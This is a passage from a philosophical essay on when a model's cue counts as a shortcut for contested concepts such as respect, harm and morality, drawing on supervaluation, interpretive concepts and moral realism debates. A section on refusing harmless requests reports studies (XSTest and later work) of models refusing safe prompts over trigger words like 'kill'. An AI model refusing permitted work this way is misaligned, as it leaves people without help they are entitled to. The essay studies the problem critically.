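Annotators who disagree about the trainee's note agree about most other messages. Conceptions A and B lead to the same verdict on six of the company's eight messages and differ only on the two that breach rank without contempt. On the agreed-core view, the company can test its model on the six and leave out the other two, because disagreement about those two doesn't cast doubt on the rest.

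Unlike a handbook or a panel of annotators, this view doesn't require anyone to choose one definition or decide whose judgment counts, as long as every candidate would give the same answers on the test cases. On the six agreed messages, the rule that classifies them by swearing has a balanced accuracy of 50% whether A or B provides the answer key. Philosophers of vagueness have a worked-out theory of how a term can be settled in some cases and unsettled in others.

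### Truth on every way of drawing the line

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, asked when a sentence containing a vague word is true. Yul Brynner is bald and Mick Jagger is not, but the meaning of "bald" doesn't settle whether Herbert, who has a little hair, is bald. People could make the word precise in many ways, for instance by setting a maximum number of hairs, and Herbert would be bald on some of these and not on others. On Fine's account, which philosophers call *supervaluation*, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

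An admissible way of drawing the line must classify the clear cases correctly, so it cannot count Jagger as bald. It must also respect the relations between words. Fine imagines a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But every admissible boundary puts the blob on exactly one side, so "the blob is pink and red" is false and "the blob is pink or red" is true. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, although it too joins two borderline sentences. A theory that only gave borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", could not account for this difference.

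Fine has since proposed a different approach to vagueness, but other authors have applied supervaluation well beyond words like "bald". List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply it to any set of competing perspectives, including moral theories. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) uses it to model disagreements in which the parties share a settled core but complete the rest in incompatible ways. None of these works discusses shortcuts in machine learning, so using supervaluation to separate shortcuts from relevant features extends the theory.

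### Three classes of feature

The extension replaces ways of making "bald" precise with admissible conceptions of respect. Let *K* be the set of admissible conceptions, and let *F*ₖ be the set of features that conception *k* treats as relevant. A feature *f* then belongs to one of three classes:

- *f* is a shortcut on every admissible conception if *F*ₖ excludes it for every *k* in *K*.
- *f* is a shortcut on some admissible conceptions if *F*ₖ excludes it for some *k* and includes it for others.
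- *f* is a shortcut on no admissible conception if *F*ₖ includes it for every *k*.

The classes apply to features, so a tester still has to show that a given model relies on a particular feature. If A and B are the only admissible conceptions, the features of the workplace messages fall into the classes as follows.

| Feature | Relevant on A | Relevant on B | A shortcut on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | No | No | Every conception |
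| Breach of rank | No | Yes | Some conceptions |
| Contempt | Yes | Yes | No conception |

If all the conceptions give the same result, a tester who finds that a model relies on swearing as a cue can say that it takes a shortcut, without adding "according to conception A". This contradicts the sceptic's claim that a diagnosis is undefined until somebody picks a conception.

For a model that judges messages by rank, the tester does have to name the conception. But both sides recognise that the model is wrong to miss the two contemptuous messages that don't breach rank, which leaves it with a balanced accuracy of 75% on the six agreed messages. Supporters of A and B can therefore agree that the model is faulty and disagree only about whether it should have used rank at all.

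Fine's point about the blob has a counterpart here. Suppose the company has one model that flags only contempt and another that flags contempt or a breach of rank. Both score 100% on the agreed messages, but they give opposite answers about the trainee's note. On every conception, one of the models is wrong about the note, but which one depends on the conception, so the company can know that it owns a faulty model without knowing which it is.

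### Who decides what is admissible

A third conception, C, defines disrespect as contempt or swearing. Its supporters think swearing is disrespectful whoever or whatever it is aimed at. Once C is added, swearing is relevant on one of three conceptions, so it moves into the same class as rank. The agreed core shrinks from six messages to five, because the message whose only feature is swearing is disrespectful under C but not under A or B. On the remaining five, the swearing rule's balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, level with the rank rule, although the model has not changed.

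Adding a conception can make an undisputed feature disputed but never the reverse, and it can remove messages from the agreed core but never add any. In the worst case, no useful test cases are left. Suppose three camps define disrespect as contempt alone, breach of rank alone and swearing alone. They agree only about messages with all three features or none. Those are the only two kinds of message in the company's training data, on which every rule scored 100%. An out-of-distribution test restricted to agreed cases would therefore have no new cases, and the sceptic would be right.

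The view therefore depends on which conceptions count as admissible, and the theory of vagueness does not settle this. Fine explains informally that an admissible boundary is one that fits some way of making the word precise, but his formal account treats admissibility as "primitive", meaning that he leaves it undefined. List and colleagues give the example that torturing babies is wrong, provided that no admissible moral theory implies otherwise. Few people will quarrel over the missing definition for "bald" or for torture, but a company that has just learned that its model reacts to swearing has an obvious motive for declaring conception C admissible.

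One reply is that admissibility depends on how people use the word, which companies don't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners would think the speaker was taking a special liberty with the word. Usage does exclude conceptions invented for the occasion, but it doesn't exclude C if the staff of some office have called swearing disrespectful for years.

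Another reply is to fix some cases in advance. Fine's boundaries all start from the same clear cases, and Gallie required the parties to a dispute to acknowledge a common exemplar. If everyone has to accept that swearing at a broken printer disrespects nobody, C is inadmissible, since it condemns the message about the printer. But then a tester no longer discovers the whole agreed core by comparing conceptions, because somebody has chosen part of it beforehand. Supporters of C will question that person's right to choose the printer case.

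A defender could instead examine the reasons supporters of C give, since Gallie's disputants have respectable arguments, not just strong feelings. Some supporters may say that swearing shows contempt for whoever has to read it. They hold conception A together with a belief about what swearing expresses, which evidence about readers and writers could disprove. Others may think swearing is disrespectful even among friends who all enjoy it. They hold a different conception, and the defender has to judge whether their argument is good enough to count.

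Another option is to require only a majority of conceptions to treat a feature as irrelevant, so that one eccentric conception cannot block a diagnosis. Rank would then be a shortcut, because A and C exclude it, and so would swearing, because A and B exclude it. But only A excludes both, so the same rule would reject the statement that rank and swearing are both shortcuts. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. If four of five conceptions had to agree, four could exclude rank and a different set of four could exclude swearing, with only three excluding both.

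List and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They consider rules that turn the verdicts of several perspectives into one overall verdict, and impose five conditions on them. The rule must work for any combination of logically consistent and complete perspectives. Whatever follows from overall truths must also be true overall. If the perspectives agree about everything, the overall verdict must match theirs. The overall status of a sentence must depend only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence. Every perspective must be able to make a difference in some situation. Supervaluation is the only rule that meets all five conditions. A tester can still use a quota, but should report each feature separately, without combining the results.

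The most practical reply is to publish the list of conceptions. The claim "Swearing is a shortcut on A and B" remains true whatever anyone decides about C. It is weaker than "on every admissible conception", but it gets stronger as the list becomes longer and more varied. If it is unclear whether a conception belongs on the list, including it is safer, because a wrong inclusion means the tester loses a diagnosis, while a wrong exclusion produces one that reasonable people could reject. Fine, who thought "admissible" might itself be vague, considers a similar policy of treating anything that looks like a borderline case as a clear borderline case.

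### Moral judgments on which annotators agree

Researchers seldom have a list of conceptions, but they can look for cases on which people agree. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses such cases to find out what certain components of language models respond to. A model that has to continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may prefer "justified" to "wrong", and researchers can locate the components that affect this preference. Those components might respond to moral subject matter, to any judgment of how somebody behaves, or merely to the word "morally". The paper's initial search compared moral phrases followed by "is morally" with neutral phrases followed by other words. The subject matter, the judgment and the word "morally" therefore appeared together, as shape and location did in the pictures of stars and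 moons.

To separate them, the researchers wrote minimal pairs, which are pairs of phrases that differ in only one respect. In each pair, one phrase is better by some standard, as in these shortened examples.

| Standard | What both phrases are about | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | A child crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | A tent, before a first camping trip | Inspecting it | Forgetting it |
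| Etiquette | The host, on arrival at a party | Greeting them | Avoiding them |
| Aesthetics | The hedges of a historic mansion | Trimming them | Hacking them |
| Evidence | A surprising statistic that somebody is about to cite | Verifying it | Trusting it |

A further group of descriptive pairs judged nobody's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain and a harvest after severe drought.

Five annotators judged 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers intended. For each pair, they chose the better version and scored from 0 to 3 how much each standard accounted for the difference. The researchers kept a pair if at least four of the five chose the intended version, at least four saw the intended kind of standard (moral, non-moral or none), and the median moral score fell within set limits. This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved a non-moral standard and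 40 were descriptive.

The researchers then gave the pairs to 14 openly available models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once with "morally" at the end and once without. They scored each answer as

*S* = *P*(positive words) − *P*(negative words),

where *P* is the probability that the model's next word is one of 14 positive words such as "acceptable", or one of 14 negative words such as "wrong". The difference in *S* between the two versions of a pair measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

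Part of the experiment concerned attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran the worse version of pair *i* but copied in the output of one head, *h*, from the better version. The resulting change in *S* is the head's effect, *e*ᵢₕ. They divided its size by the total for all heads in the model:

shareᵢₕ = |*e*ᵢₕ| / Σ |*e*ᵢₕ′|.

Using shares mattered because almost every head in the initial search had a larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. Without them, nearly the whole model would have looked "moral".

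That search had picked out ten supposedly moral heads in each model. If they were specific to morality, they would have a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners, but they did not. Averaged over the models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). When "morally" was present, disabling the ten heads typically removed 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from a separate ethics benchmark, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. The models apparently use much the same machinery for moral judgments as for other normative judgments.

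The researchers also examined features found by sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. The supposedly moral features responded mostly to the word "morally". The descriptive phrase "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them almost as strongly as a moral phrase did. Across 14 autoencoders, their activation on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99% of that on moral phrases when "morally" was present. Without the word, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its level with the word.

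Liga and colleagues do not describe this as shortcut learning, but the reasoning is the same. A detector of moral content built on these features would be detecting a word, so it would fail on the harvest example. People who disagree about stealing medicine can still accept this if they agree that good weather for crops is not a moral matter, and it is hard to think of a conception of morality on which it is.

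The finding does not show that the models' own verdicts depend on the word "morally". Without it, the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, and the models still preferred the better versions. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed something more specific to morality. The models do hold information about which standard applies. When they completed "is a matter of" after five example sentences, their top choice among the five standards matched the annotators' 81 to 92% of the time.

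It is less clear whether the shared machinery is a fault. Some psychologists regard moral judgment as a separate domain, and they might take the result as a sign that the models lack something people have. Others regard it as one use of a general capacity for evaluation, and they would expect the result. Liga and colleagues do not choose between these views.

### What agreed pairs leave out

All 15 pairs that failed the four-of-five rule did so because annotators saw a different kind of standard from the intended one, not because they disagreed about which version was better. Agreement on which version was better was 0.977, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had written each pair with a better and a worse version in mind, so the pairs contained few moral disputes and the rule removed none. Comparing two actions can also avoid a dispute that judging one of them alone would raise. People who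 disagree about whether stealing medicine for a dying child is justified would presumably agree that it is better than stealing the medicine to sell it.

The rule removed cases in which standards mix. For example, a pair might contrast a trainee correcting the director in private with the trainee doing so in front of the department. Annotators might well give this pair high scores for both morality and etiquette, and under the rule a tie between the two confirms neither. Excluding such pairs makes sense when the aim is to distinguish moral judgment from judgment about manners, but it could remove most of the interesting cases from a test of respect.

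Agreement among five people also doesn't establish agreement among conceptions. If one person in five would reject a label, five randomly chosen annotators would still pass it under a four-of-five rule 74% of the time, and if two in five would reject it, 34% of the time. Requiring all five to agree lowers these figures to 33% and 8%. Liga and colleagues checked a stricter set of 170 unanimous pairs, and the heads still showed no meaningful preference for moral content. But their five annotators were fluent non-native English speakers who were not selected to represent different moral outlooks.

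A model might also classify every agreed case correctly and take a shortcut only on disputed ones. Suppose the company's model flags all contemptuous messages, but uses length to classify the two messages that breach rank without contempt. It scores 100% on the six agreed messages. Supporters of A and B could object to it only if they agreed that length is irrelevant to the messages they disagree about.

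### Refusing harmless requests

Some practical problems lie almost entirely within the agreed core. For example, someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer wants to stop a program. People with strict views of harm and people with permissive ones can agree that answering hurts no one, so a model that refuses because of the word "kill" is taking a shortcut under almost any conception of harm.

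*XSTest* (2023) is a test suite for this fault. Its safe prompts contain words or topics common in dangerous requests. It also includes unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that never refused anything would get full marks. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe prompts. One refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was not meaningful. *XSTest* attributes the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words.

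The labels in *XSTest* should change less than most when the safety policy changes. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying different safety policies, predicts that very few of them would differ between two published policies on harm, with disagreement mainly about prompts that are safe but sensitive, such as questions about privacy. This prediction is based on how *XSTest* was built, not on measurements, but it contrasts sharply with Berlin and Swanda's finding that labels for non-violent crime depend heavily on the definition.

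Models newer than those of 2023 still have this fault. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, they replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that they expected to make no difference changed the rate by at most 2 points.

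A drop in refusals when a word is replaced with a synonym is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the two prompts ask for the same thing. Even someone who thought the request harmful would have to say that the model should refuse both. The synonym does not have to remove every refusal to show a shortcut, but the size of the drop affects what one can conclude about the model. A 3-point drop shows slight sensitivity to a word and is little evidence about whether the model has a workable concept of harm.

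*Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a research model with a more serious case of the same fault. The model makes an explicit internal decision about whether each request is safe. On *XSTest*, it refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. It refused about 170 of the 250 safe prompts, including programming questions that contained the word "kill". The model would look almost perfect on a test that used only the unsafe prompts.

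*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to training. Developers teach models to refuse by showing them harmful requests, which also contain a lot of ordinary wording. In a polite request for step-by-step instructions to build a weapon, for example, everything but the weapon is ordinary. The paper calls this ordinary wording a "refusal trigger". It reports that the harmless requests a model rejected were closer to these triggers, in the model's internal representation, than those it accepted.

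Some findings of this kind are more open to dispute than others. Zhang and colleagues also added single words to 20 harmless prompts that one of their models almost never refused. The ten words the model reacted to most strongly raised its refusal rate by 37 points compared with neutral words. But in nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been answering a different question. The words that drew the strongest reactions were mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime, and some people hold that repeating a slur is harmful in any context.

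In another test, the researchers deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" from harmless prompts, and refusals fell by 4 to 50 points. They point out that deleting these phrases changes the request. The phrases also matter only on some conceptions of harm. Someone who judges a request by what the answer would enable can ignore them, but someone who judges it by the intention it reveals will think the model was right to respond to them.

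## The view that annotators can be wrong about the concept

People who judge a request by the intention it reveals usually think that people who judge it by its consequences are mistaken about harm, but both groups could be mistaken. A written definition, a panel of annotators and an agreed core leave little room for this possibility, because each takes its standard from what some group of people writes, judges or accepts. Some philosophers hold that the correct use of a word can depend on something else, so everyone who uses it today could be wrong. They were writing about art, law, morality and the reference of words, and applying their accounts to shortcuts in machine learning extends them beyond those subjects.

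Suppose everyone in a company, including the supporters of A and B, now flags a message as disrespectful exactly when it omits the recipient's title. The annotators all stand by this rule, so a model that learns it takes no shortcut by their standard. But at least three accounts of correct use imply that the model does take a shortcut.

### Continuing an exemplar

The rival teams in Gallie's championship all take an admired past team as their exemplar. Gallie says they cannot follow it by "purely mechanical repetition", because they have to revive the old way of playing in new circumstances.

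The company's staff might similarly trace their idea of respect to its founder, who addressed everyone by title, read trainees' objections and answered them carefully. Supporters of A could stress her attention to people, and supporters of B her care for proper procedure. The title rule copies one outward sign of her conduct. A message that begins "Dear Director" and then mocks the director would satisfy the rule. On Gallie's account, a rule is a shortcut if it follows something that accompanied the exemplar's achievement but does not help to continue it. Anyone who notices this can explain it to colleagues using the founder's example, which they already accept.

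Gallie argues that such appeals can have logical force even when they don't convince everybody. He imagines a spectator who only slightly prefers one team. A rival team's performance helps her see more clearly why she had admired the exemplar, and she changes sides. Firmer supporters of her old team don't switch, but they recognise that the performance has some force and that their own team must answer it. Her change of mind is therefore more reasonable than one caused by a loud crowd.

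But he also holds that no general principle can decide which team has continued the exemplar best, so his account can be used to reject the title rule but not to rank A above B.

Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, compares Gallie's exemplars with samples of water. In Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's theory, "water" refers to whatever is of the same kind as the samples people first called "water". That kind turned out to be H₂O, which nobody knew when the word came into use, so every speaker could have accepted a wrong description of water. Evnine thinks words such as "Christianity" work in a related way. They apply to whatever is the rightful heir of a historical exemplar, which for Christianity includes the Bible and the life of Jesus. The Christian right and the Christian left in the United States emphasise different parts of that exemplar, and each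 claims to be its heir.

Giving the two groups separate names would not help. Evnine illustrates this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which an accident turns one officer into two. Both are continuous with the original man, but only one can keep his trombone. Similarly, two movements can both descend from the early church and still fight over which inherits its name and authority.

Evnine also warns against assuming that most social, political and ethical concepts are of this kind. Respect and harm have no obvious exemplar comparable to the Bible. A founder might serve as the exemplar for one company, but not for a model that people use in a hundred countries. The account fits democracy better, since Gallie could point to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality that rival parties all claim.

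### Justifying a practice

In a lecture published as *Justice for Hedgehogs to Debate* (2015), Dworkin called justice, liberty and law *interpretive concepts*. People can share an interpretive concept without an exemplar, by taking part in a practice such as calling institutions just or unjust. The best interpretation of that practice determines the concept's correct use. He compared this to interpreting a difficult poem, where one reading can be sounder than another even though a dictionary can't settle the matter. For a moral concept, the best interpretation has to make sense of what people do and show what is worth caring about in it.

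Dworkin wanted interpretations of different values to support each other, like solutions to simultaneous equations. He started from dignity, which he divided into two principles: it matters how each person's life goes, and each person is responsible for their own life. Someone who applied this to the company would ask why disrespect is objectionable. If the reason is that it treats people as unimportant, then a mocking message is objectionable even with a title, and a considerate message is fine without one. The title rule is then a shortcut, because the best justification of the practice doesn't treat titles as important in themselves. The annotators' unanimity doesn't change this, because they are misapplying a concept they share.

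This would also let a tester reject prejudiced labels that a whole community defends, which a perspectivist could not do. But somebody has to decide which justification is best, and Dworkin accepted that there is no neutral way to do this. In his view, a theory of what a moral concept means is itself a moral theory, so a tester who overrules the annotators takes a moral position.

Dworkin thought that sceptics also take disputed moral positions. If one person says that employers owe their employees medical care and another replies that this is only an opinion, the second person is committed to the view that employers do not owe it, which is also a disputed moral opinion. A sceptic could answer that refusing to accept a claim is different from accepting its opposite. After the lecture, the philosopher Martín Farrell suggested that Dworkin was using "true" to mean "supported by the best arguments",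 which a moral sceptic could accept. Dworkin replied that truth is an interpretive concept too and that what makes a claim true can differ between science and morality. Diagnosing a shortcut does not require resolving this dispute, because if some arguments about respect are better than others, annotators can all have accepted the worse ones.

### Causal regulation

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd treats moral words more like scientific ones. On his theory, a word refers to a property if causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property then *causally regulates* the use of the word. The connections can include recognising easy cases reliably, deferring to people who know more, and passing on roughly true beliefs. So two communities can define a word differently and still refer to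 the same thing.

Many of the properties Boyd has in mind are clusters of features. His example is health, which has no short definition. The features of a healthy body tend to occur together because some support others, or because shared mechanisms maintain them. Investigation reveals which features belong to the cluster, and the results can be surprising. If every doctor in some century had judged health by rosy cheeks, they would all have been using a shortcut, and later doctors could have discovered this by studying which features sustain the rest.

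Boyd suggests that moral goodness is such a cluster. It consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and the mechanisms that keep these things together. He lists attitudes of mutual respect and rules of courtesy among the probable mechanisms. On this view, the title rule could be a shortcut. Titles may have accompanied mutual respect in the company for years, but respect may be what helps people cooperate and speak freely. If departments that drop titles work together just as well, and the staff gradually stop calling messages without titles disrespectful, something other than titles was regulating the word's use.

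People learn such things partly through what Boyd calls naturally occurring social experiments. He thinks, for example, that people could not have understood democracy's role in human life before the first limited democracies existed, and that those experiments helped them see what was wrong with slavery.

The account allows for unanimous error only if the error tends to correct itself. If the staff kept going by titles no matter what they learned, it would be hard to say that anything except titles regulated their use of the word. Boyd also expects some cases to have no answer. When a thing has only some of the features in a cluster, all the facts together may not settle whether the word applies. A more precise definition would only hide this, just as a sharp line between two species would hide the intermediate populations through which one evolved from the other. The trainee's note to the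 director could be such a case, and the title rule could still be a shortcut.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued since the early 1990s that causal regulation cannot fix what moral words refer to. They adapted Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the lakes on another planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, so a visitor from Earth who said "That isn't water" would not be contradicting them.

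Moral Twin Earth differs from Earth in its moral language instead of its water. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The people of both planets use "good" to evaluate actions and to reason about well-being, and they normally give what is "good" great importance in deciding what to do.
2. On Earth, the property that regulates the word is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it is conforming to a principle that one could will as a universal law.
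3. If causal regulation fixes reference, then "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. An Earthling who calls killing one innocent person to save many "good" and a twin who says it is "not good" could therefore both be right, as with water.
5. But they seem to be disagreeing about the same thing, and at most one of them seems to be right.
6. So causal regulation does not fix the reference of moral words.

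Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call a theory of meaning "chauvinistic" if it ties a word so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements with other groups disappear. If the objection succeeds, it directly affects what counts as a shortcut. Suppose the use of "disrespectful" is regulated by contempt in one office, and by either contempt or a breach of rank in another. On a chauvinistic theory, the offices are talking about different things. A model that ignores rank would then be right about the first office and wrong about the second, and nobody could say that either office had misunderstood respect. This is close to the sceptic's claim about A and B.

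Väyrynen replies that critics tend to overlook a condition in Boyd's theory. A word refers to a property only if using the word puts people in a position to learn more about that property. Suppose people on both planets keep reasoning about what is "good" without bias or accident. If their views converge, they were very probably talking about the same property all along and had different theories of it, which fits the intuition that they disagree. If their views never converge, the two groups must differ in the role the word plays, in the beliefs they started from or in how reliable their reasoning is. But then it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good". Horgan and Timmons need a case in which the two groups clearly mean the same thing and the theory implies that they don't, and Väyrynen thinks there is no such case.

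If Väyrynen is right, whether the two offices share a concept depends partly on how they would reason in future. A tester could look for early signs of a shared concept by letting the offices exchange arguments and seeing whether their labels converge. The result would be hard to interpret, though, since people also give way to louder or more senior colleagues.

In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes that people defer to scientists about what water is but not about what is good, just or obligatory. They revise their moral views as their moral theories improve, and scientific findings matter only where a moral theory makes them relevant. He concludes that normatively significant kinds regulate moral beliefs, and that these need not be the kinds that matter in causal explanation. On this view, a difference in the psychology or social life of the two planets would not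 by itself give "good" two meanings. But a tester would now need a moral theory to identify the features relevant to respect, and Boyd's approach would lose much of its appeal, which was that ordinary investigation could help find them.

Another reply questions the link between disagreement and meaning. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) defend a different theory, on which moral words get their meaning from their roles in a community's shared moral outlook. Horgan and Timmons later extended their objection to this theory. Elliott and Isserow agree that the two communities seem to have a real dispute. They contrast this with a case where people on the other planet call actions "right" only if they involve strenuous exercise, and say that "obligatory" actions help people lose fat. It would then be tempting to say that they are just talking about fitness. But Elliott and Isserow argue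 that genuine disagreement depends on the attitudes of the people involved and does not require them to mean the same thing.

This may rescue the theory, but it helps a tester less. If the two offices can disagree without meaning the same thing, their disagreement is no evidence of a single concept that one of them could be wrong about. Jorn Sonderholm also argued in 2013 that the intuition itself is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

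### Whether there is a pattern to find

Even if the concept of respect has a correct use, a model could learn it only if the cases share something it can detect. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell doubted that the cases of an evaluative concept share anything that can be described in neutral terms. If a neutral description could pick out the courageous acts, an outsider could use it to predict a community's verdicts on new acts without trying to understand what the community admires. McDowell thought the outsider might fail because the concept may be what philosophers call *shapeless*, meaning that the acts form no recognisable group from a neutral point of view.

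The example of respect makes the idea plausible. Taking off a hat in a church can show respect, and so can putting one on in a synagogue. An outsider's rule, such as "follow the local custom", would have exceptions, because people can follow a custom sarcastically, and breaking one to help someone who has fainted isn't disrespectful. Each corrected rule has further exceptions, and a person who understands why respect matters seems able to anticipate them.

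McDowell's view is compatible with the principle that two acts cannot differ in respectfulness without also differing in some other way. That principle implies only that each verdict has some basis in the facts, not that all respectful acts share a neutral feature.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to arguments of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), where they oppose the view that no general principles connect the descriptive features of acts with whether they are right or wrong. They point out that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in ways that others can follow. If the cases had nothing descriptive in common, a learner could not work out from any number of examples how to apply the word to new ones. They conclude that there must be a pattern, though perhaps one that nobody can write down.

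There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting the company's eight kinds of message into disrespectful and acceptable. The training data contain only two of the kinds, so 2⁶ = 64 of the rules fit them. If each of the 64 were equally likely to be correct, a learner could expect to get only half of the other six kinds right, whatever method it used. A newcomer who sees the same examples and then agrees with their colleagues about the rest must already favour some of the 64 rules over others.

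McDowell's defenders can say that shared concerns enable a newcomer to apply the concept. The newcomer knows what it is like to be treated as unimportant, and looks for that. But this doesn't quite answer the argument, because the newcomer still has to recognise the treatment from words, tone and circumstances. If people do so consistently, their verdicts depend on those features in some regular way. The remaining dispute is whether anything could discover that regularity without sharing or understanding the concerns behind it.

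If evaluative concepts are shapeless, every rule stated in purely descriptive terms fails in some cases, so a detector that relied on one would eventually misclassify a message, however many features it used. Calling its rule a shortcut would not distinguish it from its rivals, which would have the same problem. It would be more useful to report where each detector fails and how common those cases are. An intended solution could still exist, but its relevant features would have to be evaluative. Conception A already relies on such a feature, contempt, which is no easier to define in neutral terms than disrespect.

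If there is a pattern, an intended solution exists although nobody can state it. Similarly, speakers of a language can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. The language models that Liga and colleagues tested ranked comforting a crying child above mocking the child, which suggests that models can learn at least part of the pattern from text. But the pairs of actions in the test had clear answers, and the models had learned from text written by people who care about children.

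The argument from learning also shows less than a tester needs. Children could learn conception A, conception B or the rule about titles from examples. Each would give them a pattern to continue, and the title rule would probably be the easiest to learn. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a reason to expect a pattern behind any consistent usage, but what people call disrespectful can follow a pattern because they consistently make the same mistakes.

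### Negotiating how to use a word

If each camp has learned its own pattern, the camps may mean different things by "disrespectful". David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell accept that this can happen in real moral disputes. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), they argue that people can disagree about how to use a word by using it, without talking about the word itself. They call this *metalinguistic negotiation*.

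In one of their examples, two speakers disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses "torture" for any infliction of severe suffering to punish someone or get information, while the other reserves it for pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. They can agree on exactly what happens to the prisoner, and each may be speaking truly, given what they mean by the word. Their disagreement is still serious, because laws and moral rules forbid "torture", so how people use the word affects what happens to prisoners.

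This explains why the parties don't settle for using two different words. Evnine's theory of heirs explains it too, but there the rivals want the authority of a tradition, while in Plunkett and Sundell's account they want control over a word that has consequences. Plunkett and Sundell's account may fit the supporters of A and B if the company issues warnings for disrespectful messages. A supporter of B who flags the trainee's note is then in effect proposing that the company warn trainees who correct directors in public.

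Plunkett and Sundell's account competes with Dworkin's, on which annotators can be wrong about a concept. Suppose the whole staff use "disrespectful" to mean that a message omits the recipient's title. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, their labels are correct given that meaning, and a model that learned the rule has learned their concept. A critic can still argue that they ought to use the word differently, for the same reasons Dworkin would give. The company should change its labels on either account. But on Dworkin's, the model shares the annotators' mistake about respect, while on Plunkett and Sundell's, it has accurately learned a concept that the company should stop using.

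The way people describe changing their minds seems to favour Dworkin. In his example, a father who learns from his children that an act was unfair says that he was wrong about fairness, not that he used to mean something else by the word. A defender of metalinguistic negotiation can reply that people often cannot tell whether they are arguing about the world or about how to use a word. That reply is reasonable, but if it is right, a tester could not find out which kind of dispute the annotators were having simply by asking them, which weakens the evidence on both sides.

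The rival account also allows for mistakes. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, speakers are arguing about how they *should* use a word. If that question has better and worse answers, all the annotators can agree on a worse one, although their mistake is then about how to use the word "disrespectful".

### A standard that nobody can consult

An engineer may accept all this and still object that it doesn't help in practice. A test needs an answer key, and appealing to the rightful heir of an exemplar, the best justification of a practice, or the property that regulates a word doesn't supply one. Somebody will have to write the key, and the engineer may suspect that "the correct use of the concept" will be whatever that person believes.

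Dworkin's distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy answers part of this objection. Someone who has considered every argument and still can't decide is uncertain, but the further claim that there is no right answer needs its own argument. Being unable to consult the standard is a kind of uncertainty. Dworkin thought ties were very unlikely in law, where judges can draw on a century of statutes and decisions, but he allowed that they were more plausible where there was little material to interpret, which describes a single company's customs about titles and rank.

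Boyd could add that scientists rarely have direct access to their standard either. They measure things with instruments whose design depends on current theories, and use the results to improve both the instruments and the theories. The starting point can be poor, and Boyd notes that chemistry began in the seventeenth century with a theory of matter that was quite far from the truth. On this model, the company's answer key is an instrument. When Berlin and Swanda found a gap in their definition of hate speech, they were correcting an instrument, and that makes more sense if the instrument had something to measure. Respect fits this model less well than chemistry does, because chemists can check a theory by predicting the result of an experiment, and it is less clear what would count as a failed prediction about respect.

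A tester can also score a model without knowing which key is right. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the correct account of disrespect and a 30% chance that B is. The expected balanced accuracy of the rule that goes only by rank is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 83% ≈ 60%.

The figure is 95% for the contempt rule and 82.5% for the rule that flags contempt or a breach of rank. The contempt rule does better than the broader rule as long as the tester's confidence in B is below 60%. It also does at least as well as the rank rule whatever the tester believes, because it does better on A and equally well on B. People who put different odds on A and B can therefore agree on the comparison with the rank rule.

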